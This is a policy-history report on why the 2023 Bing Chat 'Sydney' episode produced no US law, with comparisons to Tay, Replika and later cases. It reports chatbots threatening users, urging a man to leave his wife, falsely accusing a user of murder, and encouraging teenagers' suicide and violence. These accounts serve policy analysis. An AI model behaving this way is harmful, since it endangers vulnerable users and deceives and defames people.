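| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | Seven companies promised safety tests, information sharing and labels on AI-generated audio and images | Eight more companies joined in September, but the promises remained voluntary |
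| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Licences, an oversight body, liability for harm, disclosure rules and export controls | The Senate never voted on it |
| Executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | Required developers of the largest models to report their training and safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the bill. Section 230 is part of a 1996 law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, had explained it in May by comparing a website to a billboard. A person slandered on a billboard can sue whoever wrote the slander, but not the company that owns the billboard. A chatbot's maker is in a different position because, as Marcus told Graham, there is a "fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content". Altman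 said that OpenAI was not claiming the protection.

The bill would therefore have settled a point that OpenAI had already partly conceded. It would have mattered more for Bing Chat than for ChatGPT, because Bing Chat summarised other people's web pages and Microsoft could have argued that some of its answers merely passed on what others had written. That argument would not have covered the threats to von Hagen or the accusation against O'Brien, which were the chatbot's own words. Even without Section 230, O'Brien would have had trouble suing for defamation, since the chatbot had made the accusation only to him. When the two senators described the bill in their opening remarks in July, Hawley called it the first bipartisan bill in the Senate to put safeguards around AI, and neither mentioned Bing.

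Microsoft and OpenAI both signed the White House commitments. Blumenthal welcomed them in July but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". The promises about particular models also applied only to future systems more powerful than any then on the market, and the published text listed GPT-4 among those already released. The companies had therefore not promised to test the kind of model behind Sydney.

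President Biden's executive order had a similar limit. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that. The order also told government agencies to write guidelines for testing AI systems, with an emphasis on weapons, hacking and fraud. Hostile chatbot behavior was a much lower priority. Because the order rested on the president's authority alone, his successor was able to cancel it on his first day in office.

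The framework was the most ambitious of the four. At the September hearing, Blumenthal summarised it as a licensing regime for high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, protections for national security, disclosure of what models can and cannot do, and liability for harms such as breaches of privacy. His summary did not mention Bing, but Hawley, his co-author, brought it up within the hour. Smith called the framework "a very strong and positive step". Ossoff then spent several minutes asking who would need a licence, and for what. Smith thought it should mostly be a licence to release a model, but said the answer might vary by case.

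Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Kennedy, on the same panel, expected "baby steps" and thought Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked as if somebody had designed it on purpose. He and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed a bill to tell consumers when an AI system had produced what they were reading and who owned the system, both of which Sydney's testers already knew. On the day of the hearing, Klobuchar, Hawley and two colleagues introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Congress passed neither bill.

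Bennet's preferred remedy, a federal commission to oversee digital platforms, predated Bing Chat. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, told the May hearing that he and Bennet had proposed the commission in the previous Congress and planned to introduce it again. The bill to create it did not pass. Sydney gave Bennet new examples to support his longstanding concern about technology companies, and much the same is true of Hawley, who treated the chatbot as the next stage of social media.

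### Regulators in the US and Europe

Marcus had told the senators that existing American agencies could respond to AI in some ways, and named the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a new law. In July 2023 the press reported that it had opened an investigation of OpenAI, and the Washington Post published the agency's demand for documents. Among other things, the FTC wanted to know how OpenAI dealt with false or disparaging statements its products made about real people. O'Brien had complained about such statements from Bing Chat, but the FTC was investigating Microsoft's supplier, OpenAI, rather than Microsoft.

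Senators often described the European Union as ahead of them. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before Bing Chat existed, so the episode cannot have prompted it. The original proposal sorted AI systems by how dangerous their uses were, the approach Montgomery recommended in May. This approach did not fit general-purpose chatbots well, for the reason Hirono gave. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of the underlying models. Negotiators agreed on a version of these in December, and the law entered into force in August 2024.

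The final Act requires the maker of a chatbot to ensure that users know they are dealing with a machine, which Roose and von Hagen already knew. The Act also bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A regulator might try to apply that ban to a chatbot that pressed a user to leave his marriage, as Bing Chat did with Roose, but it would have to show significant harm, which could be hard because Roose stayed married.

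The EU later used binding powers over Bing's chatbot under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large search engines to assess the risks they create. In May 2024 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents about the generative AI in Bing, under threat of fines, after the company had failed to answer some of its earlier questions. The Commission was concerned about false answers and faked images before that year's European elections. No American official had comparable power to demand the answers that Bennet had requested.

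The British government chose not to legislate. In a policy paper published on 29 March 2023, it asked existing regulators to apply common principles, such as safety and fairness, within their own fields. In November it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up an institute to test advanced models. Like the July hearing in Washington, the summit focused on the risk that people might misuse the most powerful systems or lose control of them. The institute could test models before release, as Marcus and Amodei had asked, but only if the companies agreed to provide them.

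## Why no law followed: the candidate explanations

Bennet and Hawley both cited Bing Chat's behaviour in their arguments in 2023, but neither wrote a bill about it. At least seven explanations are plausible, and several could be true at once. Political scientists have studied since the 1970s why some shocking events lead to laws and others don't, and their work helps to weigh these explanations.

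### How an event becomes a law

The political scientist John Kingdon based his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that his model is meant for situations in which people can think about the same problem in more than one way. The model has three streams of activity. The problem stream consists of the conditions that people in government come to see as needing a response. In the policy stream, specialists develop and refine proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration and the national mood.

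The streams are largely independent. A law becomes possible when somebody joins a recognised problem to an available proposal at a politically favourable moment, which Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates who try to do this can prepare for a window but can't create one, and Kingdon described them as "surfers waiting for the big wave", a phrase quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*.

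The proposal therefore usually has to exist before the event. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that attention often lurches to another problem before policymakers can consider options from scratch, and that most windows close before anyone exploits them. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, summarises Kingdon's reasons why a window closes: the problem may seem to be fixed, the crisis may pass, a key person may leave, people may decide the effort is going nowhere, or no single alternative may emerge. Several of the explanations for why no law followed Bing Chat are on that list.

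Kingdon also popularised the idea of a focusing event. He thought problems often need "a little push" from something such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed the term to sudden events that happen at a particular time and place. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups then fight to widen the argument or contain it.

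Two decades later, Birkland was less sure how much focusing events achieve. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he calls his original theory "rather mechanistic" and says there is no guarantee an event will change any policy. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it needs what Kingdon called an accompaniment, meaning ideas already in circulation. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years.

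The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about public attention. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays prominent briefly, then fades while still largely unresolved. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages: the pre-problem state, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, realising the costs of significant progress, gradual decline of interest, and the post-problem state. It also tested the idea on government organisations and found that their activity peaks during or immediately after the height of public concern. If that holds generally, a proposal that arrives seven months after the headlines has missed its best chance.

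### Scoring the episode

Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, harmful, concentrated in a specific community, and known to the public and to policymakers at the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until afterwards. He has looked for effects over the following two years, a period that ended in February 2025 for Bing Chat.

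The episode was rare and sudden. Its nearest precedent was Tay, which had insulted groups of people in public seven years earlier, whereas Bing Chat professed love to a user in private. The story reached the front page within days.

The Sydney episode meets Birkland's harm criterion only partly, at most. Nobody is known to have suffered physical injury or lost money. Roose slept badly, and the chatbot falsely accused O'Brien of murder. Birkland also counts events that suggest potential harm, and this one did, as Bennet argued on behalf of teenagers. But such an event influences people only if they accept the prediction of harm, whereas the damage from an oil slick on a beach is already visible.

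The episode fits Birkland's criteria least well on concentration, which can be in either a place or a community of interest. Bing Chat's testers were scattered across many countries and had little in common except having joined a waiting list. Reporters were the closest thing to an affected community, which helps explain the volume of coverage, but they didn't organise to demand protection from chatbots. Birkland found that after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups appeared before congressional committees more often and named particular spills more often. Those groups had photographs of oiled birds in a wilderness that Americans thought of as pristine, whereas the images of Sydney were screenshots of text, many of them funny.

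Bing Chat meets the test that officials and the public learn of an event at the same time, with some qualifications. Bennet's staff learned about the chatbot from the same newspapers as everybody else, so no official had time to manage the story before it became public. Programmers had seen the screenshots a few days earlier, and Gupta's complaint had been on Microsoft's support forum since November, but neither made much difference to what Congress knew. The larger qualification is that much of the public never heard the story, if polls on ChatGPT are a guide.

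Bing Chat meets two of Birkland's criteria, partly meets a third and nearly fails the fourth. Birkland also measured an event's size by deaths and property damage, and its scope by the number of people it might reasonably affect. Bing Chat ranks very low on those measures, so his approach would lead one to expect a modest effect on the agenda. That is roughly what happened, with a letter in March and a few minutes of argument in September.

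Sydney makes more sense as one of Kingdon's symbols. His example was the CAT scanner, which became a symbol of rising medical costs because people already had a vague sense that expensive machines were driving them up. He wrote that such symbols reinforce something already happening. Birkland would keep symbols separate from events, but he also argues that a large event can become a symbol, which people then interpret to suit their goals. Sydney quickly became such a symbol. Bennet and Hawley used it to represent what technology companies do to children, while Leahy used it to represent the danger of systems nobody understands. A symbol this flexible is useful in speeches but gives legislators no guidance on what to put in a bill.

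### Harm, repair and blame

The simplest explanation is that nobody was hurt. Legislators tend to act for identifiable victims, and Hawley could cite only a hypothetical 13-year-old and a journalist who stayed married after Sydney urged him to leave his wife. Later cases in which families blamed a chatbot for a death did lead to laws.

Yet the absence of an injury can't fully explain why no law followed, even in 2023. In March of that year Belgian newspapers reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and in May Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that seemed to have encouraged a suicide. Congress passed nothing in response, perhaps because the death happened abroad and involved a small company. But in March 2018 a test car that Uber was operating in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Congress, which was already considering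 a bill on self-driving cars, still didn't pass one. An injury may be close to necessary for a law like this, but it isn't sufficient.

Another explanation is that Microsoft made the problem seem fixed by capping conversations. The Commons Library lists this first among the reasons a policy window closes. The cap also deprived politicians of a demonstration. Blumenthal opened the May hearing with an AI imitation of his own voice, but nobody could have relied on Bing Chat to declare its love for a user that day.

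This explanation has two problems. The repair didn't persuade the two senators who cared most, since Bennet's letter ignored it and Hawley was unimpressed. The cap also arrived in the middle of the peak in coverage, when Downs would have expected interest to fall anyway, so any decline afterwards would look like its effect.

Microsoft could also blame the user, as it did in February and as Smith did in the Senate. The nuclear industry responded to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in a comparable way. According to Birkland, the partial meltdown did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, and the industry argued that its layers of safety equipment had worked. It was much more willing to discuss the accident with Congress than the oil companies were to discuss the *Exxon Valdez*. When harm is ambiguous, a company can present a failure as a test it passed, much as Smith did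 when he volunteered that Microsoft had fixed the problem.

The argument that the user was to blame is a weak explanation for the lack of a law. Smith made it in September, after seven months without a bill, and Hawley immediately rejected it. The argument may have made some politicians less interested in taking up the issue, but there is no record of one saying so.

### What the experts disagreed about

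The specialists diagnosed Sydney differently, so a legislator who consulted them would have heard at least three remedies: better-informed users, a mandatory test before release, or rules for future models.

Birkland gives a reason to doubt that agreement would have produced a law. He once assumed that events make it easier to choose a policy by reducing ambiguity, but he later concluded that some ambiguity leaves room for compromise. By his account, the September 11 attacks raised a wide range of questions about aviation security, not only the two most obvious, passenger screening and cockpit doors. Congress still legislated on those two subjects and many others.

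The debate over Sydney's training took place on LessWrong, in academic papers and in a few interviews. No one mentioned Bing Chat in the opening statements or first round of questions at the Senate hearing in May, so the experts' disagreement about it is very unlikely to have deterred the senators from legislating. Their uncertainty was about AI generally. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023) quotes Hawley on putting guardrails in place: "But what does that mean? I don't know."

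### The bills that were ready

In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already contained relevant proposals when Sydney appeared. Anna Lenhart, a researcher at George Washington University and former congressional staff member, began circulating a list of relevant bills on 12 April 2023, after the New York Times had reported that Congress had yet to propose laws to protect people from AI. Current and former congressional staff added to the list. *Federal AI Legislation* (Lenhart, 2023) analyses bills from the Congress of 2021 and 2022 that might apply to chatbots and other systems that generate content. Its chapters on new agencies, risk assessment and data protection alone cover more than 20 bills, and further chapters cover product design and competition. None of the bills had reached the president.

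Many bills were proposed, but that does not mean any of them would have covered what Bing Chat did. The table below summarizes six from the list, following Lenhart. The last column shows whether each would have applied to Sydney.

| Bill | Main sponsors in the Senate or House | What it would have done | Would it have applied to Sydney? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Platform Commission Act | Bennet, Welch | Created an agency to write rules for online platforms | Possibly, if the agency had chosen to write a rule |
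| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Wyden, Booker, Clarke | Required assessments of automated systems used in decisions on jobs, housing, credit and the like | No, a conversation about love isn't such a decision |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Blumenthal, Blackburn | Required risk assessments, safeguards and outside audits for services that minors are likely to use | Probably, where children were concerned |
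| Data Care Act | Schatz | Banned companies from using personal data to benefit themselves at users' expense in harmful or highly offensive ways | Only if Microsoft had benefited from the chatbot's behaviour |
| Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act | Markey, Matsui | Banned platforms from using algorithms that are not "safe and effective" | Unlikely, because "safe" meant free of unjustified discrimination |
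| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Pallone, McMorris Rodgers | Limited data collection and made large companies assess their algorithms for harm, including harm to minors | Partly, through the assessments |

Most of these bills came out of earlier arguments about social media, privacy and discrimination. Under the Markey and Matsui bill, a chatbot that threatened everyone equally could have counted as safe. The privacy bills dealt mainly with information that companies hold or infer about people, but the chatbot made up its accusation against O'Brien. Another bill on Lenhart's list would have protected employees who gave the FTC evidence of illegal conduct, but nobody has shown that the Indian test broke a law.

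Section 230 was a further complication because several of the bills apply to an "interactive computer service", the term it uses for the websites it protects. Lenhart had to analyse some of the bills twice, once assuming that a chatbot counts as one and once assuming that it doesn't. The courts hadn't settled the question. On 21 February 2023, five days after Roose's column, the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations. Justice Neil Gorsuch said during the argument that AI can generate content of its own, and suggested that the law wouldn't protect such content. Gibson Dunn's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's client summary, notes that Blumenthal's subcommittee held a hearing in March following the argument. The Court decided the case in May without ruling on the scope of Section 230.

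Sydney could illustrate two live disputes in the Senate, one over children's safety online and one over Section 230. Both had sponsors, staff and draft texts, but no comparable group was working on chatbots that behave erratically towards adults. Committees were also dividing AI between them. On 16 May, the day Altman testified, a second Senate committee held a hearing on the government's own use of AI. Gibson Dunn's summary of the Judiciary hearing groups the senators' main concerns under elections, intellectual property, privacy, jobs and competition, none of which covers a hostile search assistant.

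Birkland's work on school shootings suggests why Sydney ended up tied to two issues, protecting minors and deciding who can sue. Journalists and members of Congress blamed the shootings on guns, video games, lax parenting and much else, but Congress passed only what it could legislate about, which was harsher criminal penalties and money for school security. It can't easily regulate the content of entertainment, because the US Constitution protects speech. A law telling a company how polite or unromantic its chatbot must be would run into a similar problem. Congress is more used to legislating about protecting minors and who can sue.

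The explanation that no bill fitted is therefore about half right. The Kids Online Safety Act counts against it, because that bill covered Hawley's complaint and still didn't become law. Its definition includes online platforms that a minor is "reasonably likely" to use, which Lenhart thought would take in most chatbots of the kind. Its lead sponsor, Blumenthal, chaired the hearings at which Hawley and Smith argued about 13-year-olds. He and Blackburn reintroduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, well within Birkland's two years. The House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

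### A crowded spring

Eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published the open letter calling for a pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei among others, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bing Chat's declarations of love to a columnist were minor compared with that risk.

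Coverage of Sydney had thinned out by early March, before GPT-4 was released, so GPT-4 can't have displaced the story. It may have prevented a revival. Kingdon observed that events close together in time can reinforce each other, because a second accident suggests that the first was not a fluke. A mid-air collision over San Diego in 1978 and a crash in Chicago the next year, for example, put aviation safety on the minds of the transport specialists he interviewed. The events of spring 2023 drew attention to AI but didn't add to the evidence about Sydney, because GPT-4 was mostly a success and the letters were about what later systems might do.

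Politicians were becoming more interested in AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, said in April that he was preparing a framework to require independent testing of AI before release, a requirement that would have been relevant to Bing Chat. He met three colleagues from both parties the day after Altman's testimony, and told the Senate that Congress had "to move fast". Any policy window that opened in 2023 was for AI as a whole, and it was wider in May than in February. The displacement is better described as a change in which problem concerned people. In February it was how a product treated its users, and by summer it was how dangerous the next generation of models would be.

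### When everyone is in favour

Unusually, the companies were asking for rules, which might have been expected to speed up legislation. IBM had called for risk-based regulation for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Government, and Altman wanted a licensing agency. By September, Smith was endorsing the senators' framework.

The companies' support for regulation may have made a law less likely. Gibson Dunn found general agreement among senators and witnesses that the government should regulate AI, but no agreement on how or how much. It is easy to endorse regulation when nobody has said what it would require. When oil companies resist a bill on tankers, the dispute is clear and a senator can win or lose it. There was no such fight over AI in the spring of 2023, so there was less pressure to agree on a text. In the terms of the Commons Library's list, no single alternative emerged.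 Altman's licensing proposal also suited the companies because it was aimed at systems more capable than those on sale, and so would not have covered products like Bing Chat.

The 2023 record doesn't settle whether the companies intended this. Endorsement by business usually makes a bill easier to pass. The terms were also unsettled for reasons unrelated to the companies. Blumenthal said that Congress lacked the expertise, and Jordan Shapiro of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, warned that regulating the whole technology would hurt innovation and that it was better to define specific harms. She suggested disclosure in political advertising as an easy first step. Klobuchar, Booker and Bennet had introduced a narrow bill on exactly that earlier in the same week, with an election approaching, and it didn't pass either, so vagueness can't have been what stopped it.

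Altman sounded relaxed about whether Congress would act. He told reporters after the hearing that if it didn't, the industry would do "what we think we should do anyway".

### The deflationary reply

All seven explanations assume that the lack of a law needs explaining, but it may not. Dick Durbin, then the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, told Bloomberg in May 2023, "It will be amazing if we do something."

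The figures support him. In 2021 and 2022 members of Congress introduced about 15,000 bills and Congress enacted 362 public laws, a success rate of between 2% and 3%. Most bills about AI also failed. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual compilation of statistics, reported in April 2023 that 2% of federal AI bills had become law in 2021 and 10% in 2022. Lenhart's list includes only proposals that hadn't become law, so it shows how many had failed but not how often such bills fail.

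Counting bills is a crude way to answer the question, because many bills have no serious chance of passing and were not prompted by any event. The record after well-known technology scandals is more relevant, though the sample is tiny.

| Event | Federal law within two years |
|---|---|
| Edward Snowden reveals mass surveillance by the US government, June 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act, June 2015, which ended the bulk collection of phone records |
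| Equifax, a credit-reporting company, discloses a huge theft of personal data, September 2017 | A banking law of May 2018 made it free to freeze one's credit file |
| Newspapers report that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica exploited Facebook users' data, March 2018 | None on how companies use such data |
| Uber's self-driving test car kills a pedestrian, March 2018 | None on self-driving cars |
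| Frances Haugen leaks Facebook's research on harm to teenagers, autumn 2021 | None on social media and teenagers |

Congress passed legislation after two of the five scandals. The surveillance law concerned the government's own conduct, and members had to vote because parts of the Patriot Act were about to expire. The Equifax measure was a small consumer right inside a larger banking bill. Congress did not set rules for how a company must design a digital product in any of the five cases. These are famous cases chosen by hand, so they don't give a precise rate, but Bing Chat was a smaller scandal than any of them, and it would have been surprising if it had led to more legislation than they did.

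The low base rate of such laws limits how much the other explanations can add. If, hypothetically, Congress passed a relevant law after one technology scandal in ten, even a factor that made a law after Sydney impossible would have lowered the chance only from 10% to zero. There would already have been a 90% chance of no law before considering whether a user was hurt or how quickly Microsoft responded.

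The low rate at which Congress regulates technology summarizes past failures but does not explain them. Each failure had causes, quite possibly including the ones on this list. Some causes are structural. A bill must pass both chambers and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and even a bill with broad support can stall, as the Kids Online Safety Act did.

The low rate also applies only to Congress. The AI Index found that US states enacted 35% of their AI bills in 2022, more than three times the federal share. A state legislator worried by Sydney had a much better chance of passing a law, so the usual failure of bills is a weaker explanation for the lack of a state law.

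### What 2023 can and cannot settle

The record of 2023 weakens four of the explanations. GPT-4 and the open letters came too late to explain the drop in coverage, Smith's attempt to blame the user came even later, and the experts' disagreement about Sydney had no visible effect on the hearings. The claim that no bill fitted holds for adults but not for children, and it explains quite well why senators talked about 13-year-olds when the known victims were adult men.

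The evidence can't distinguish between three explanations for why no law followed: nobody was injured, Microsoft acted within days, and Congress seldom legislates on technology. All three were true throughout 2023, and each would lead us to expect no law. The companies' friendliness to regulation can't be tested as an explanation either, because they were friendly to nearly every AI proposal that year and none passed. With only one episode and one outcome, there is nothing to compare. Telling the explanations apart would require a chatbot involved in someone's death, a company that changed its product afterwards, and a legislature that passes more laws than Congress.

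## Chatbot cases that did lead to law

### Tay and Replika

Two chatbots caused trouble for their makers before Bing Chat did. Tay led to no legal consequences, but a regulator issued a binding order over Replika.

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company had designed it to chat like a young American and to learn from the people who wrote to it. Some users, many of them from the message board 4chan, found that Tay would repeat whatever they dictated and used this to make it post racist abuse. Within about 16 hours Tay had praised Hitler and insulted the game developer Zoë Quinn, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. No legislature or regulator appears to have acted.

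Most of the explanations offered for Bing Chat also apply to Tay. No one is known to have suffered lasting harm, Microsoft acted within a day, and Congress had no chatbot bill ready. Microsoft also had better grounds for blaming users with Tay, because they had dictated many of the worst posts. The company withdrew Tay but only shortened Bing Chat's conversations, and no law followed in either case, so how thoroughly Microsoft fixed the problem may have had little effect on whether legislation followed.

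Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, is a companion chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. On 2 February 2023, five days before Bing Chat's launch, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority had read press reports of sexual replies unsuitable for children, and it found that the app did nothing to keep children out. It also thought a chatbot built to affect people's moods could be risky for young or emotionally fragile users.

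EU law requires a company to have a legal ground for handling personal data. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority argued that Luka, which makes the chatbot Replika, could not rely on a contract with users who were too young to make one. Luka had 20 days to reply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It removed erotic role-play for all users that month, which distressed people who thought of the chatbot as a partner, and restored it for existing users in March. In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million.

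The authority did not need a new law or a named victim to act. It also acted against a larger company when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, after a data leak. It does not seem to have done the same to Bing Chat, probably because a chatbot declaring its love to an adult raises no obvious question about personal data.

### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people create and talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the chatbots had groomed him sexually, posed as romantic partners and as licensed therapists, and had no way to alert an adult when he wrote about suicide. Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech.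 In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case go ahead.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for homework, then confided in it for months. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. His father, Matthew, later told senators that the chatbot had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had, and had offered to write Adam's suicide note. He said it had also discouraged Adam from leaving a sign that might have led his family to stop him.

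The chatbot had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times, but the conversations continued. Brad Smith had told the Senate that Microsoft's filters would prevent this kind of failure in its own product.

OpenAI denied responsibility in court and attributed the death to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT, including his breach of its terms of use. Smith had similarly blamed the user over Bing Chat. That defence is harder to make about a 16-year-old in distress who was not testing the chatbot.

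No court has decided whether either chatbot caused a death. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that Character.AI settled with several families, including Garcia's, in January 2026, and that the Raines' case was still pending in September. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots.

One of the settled cases involved Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Two months earlier, Josh Hawley had asked Smith what Bing Chat might say to a 13-year-old. Juliana's family learned about her conversations with Character.AI from an analysis of her phone, and her story became widely known only in September 2025, so her death could not have served as a focusing event in 2023.

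### The parents' testimony

Hawley, now in the majority and chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime, held a hearing on chatbots on 16 September 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued. The news site Tech Policy Press published a record of it (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). The witnesses were Garcia, Matthew Raine, a mother from Texas who testified as Jane Doe, and two experts on children's safety. Five days before the hearing, the FTC had used its existing powers to demand information about companion chatbots from seven companies, which did not include Microsoft.

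Doe said her autistic son had downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when the app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and over. He stopped eating, began to cut himself and was now living in a treatment centre. The chatbot had told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. When she sued, the company tried to limit her case by arguing that her son, at 15, had accepted a contract that sent disputes to private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia said that Character.AI had called her son's last messages confidential trade secrets.

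Some of the testimony repeated the argument over Bing Chat, although no senator or witness mentioned Bing or Sydney. Raine accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing into a week to beat its competitors. He also quoted Altman on releasing AI systems to get feedback while the stakes were relatively low, and asked, "low stakes for who?" Microsoft had defended its public test of Bing Chat with reasoning similar to Altman's.

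Altman published an article that morning promising new protections for teenagers. Chalfant (2025) suggested in *Uncommon bonds* that companies might be tightening their rules to ward off federal regulation. Hawley was not reassured. He read out some of ChatGPT's messages to Adam and then said, "That's the company that today says, 'Oh, don't worry, we're going to do better.'"

Senator Hawley wanted to start by letting victims sue, and Senator Dick Durbin was preparing a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would give them a federal right to do so. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the broad framework he and Hawley had written in 2023 might cover the problem, but that what the parents described "demands action on its own". A few days later Hawley told Chalfant that Congress could quickly bar companion chatbots for minors or require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and he described lawsuits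 as a longer-term solution.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Meta Targeted in Bill to Restrict Chatbots for Kids* (2025) linked the bill directly to the parents' testimony. Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, described it as a response to cases of children driven to suicide by companion chatbots.

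None of the GUARD Act's main sponsors appears to have cited Bing. In Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, Hawley objected to chatbots that use "fake empathy" and encourage suicide. PYMNTS quoted Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, as citing "multiple alarming incidents" in recent months, and she named suicide and sensual conversations with minors. Reuters had reported in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have such conversations. Senator Blumenthal's office's *Blumenthal & Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots* gives sexual abuse, self-harm and suicide as his reasons for supporting the bill. The opening findings of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) name no company or incident.

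The bill nevertheless addresses the points Hawley raised with Smith in 2023. Hawley had asked for a higher minimum age, and the bill would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots. He had also asked how Microsoft checked ages. The bill would require proof such as official identification, bank records or age data from a phone's operating system, so asking for a birth date would no longer be enough. Smith had objected that an eighth grader might want help with algebra. The bill would let children go on using ordinary chatbots, and it would exempt chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as a mathematics tutor.

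The bill does not give families the right to sue, a remedy Hawley had promoted in both years. Only the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue a company under it.

The bill's first version might not have covered Sydney. It defined a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage friendship, emotional interaction or something like therapy, and Microsoft could have argued that it had designed a search assistant. The Judiciary Committee rewrote the definition to depend on behaviour. It now covers a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways. The first is to keep expressing affection or to draw emotional disclosures from the user. The second is to keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity". Sydney arguably did both in its second hour with Kevin Roose, though a court might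 still ask whether a small number of such conversations made Bing Chat a companion. The bill would have done little for Roose beyond requiring a notice that he was talking to a machine.

The committee also limited the account and age-check requirements, which had applied to all chatbot users, to users of companion chatbots. It replaced the reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human with a notice at the start of each conversation, and raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000.

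The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says more than 400 parents had written to the committee, and that Garcia and Adam Raine's mother, Maria, attended the vote. Representative Moore's office (2026) promoted a House version the same day. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil-liberties and privacy groups objected to the wording as too broad.

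The bill went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May and appears to have stayed there. An undated campaign page, *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, calls it "pending floor action". The bill will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The bill also competes with other proposals. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes another Senate chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, which Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced in June. That month the House passed a children's online safety package, 266 to 117. Blumenthal's older Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, but the House left that duty out of its version. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that another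 Senate committee then advanced four proposals, some about chatbots, that would conflict with the House package.

Blumenthal tried to pass his bill without a recorded vote just before the November election recess, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*, Paul argued that the duty of care would push platforms to restrict lawful speech. Supporters of a federal law had victims to point to, a drafted text and backing from both parties, but they could not agree on a single bill or overcome one senator's objection.

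### The state laws

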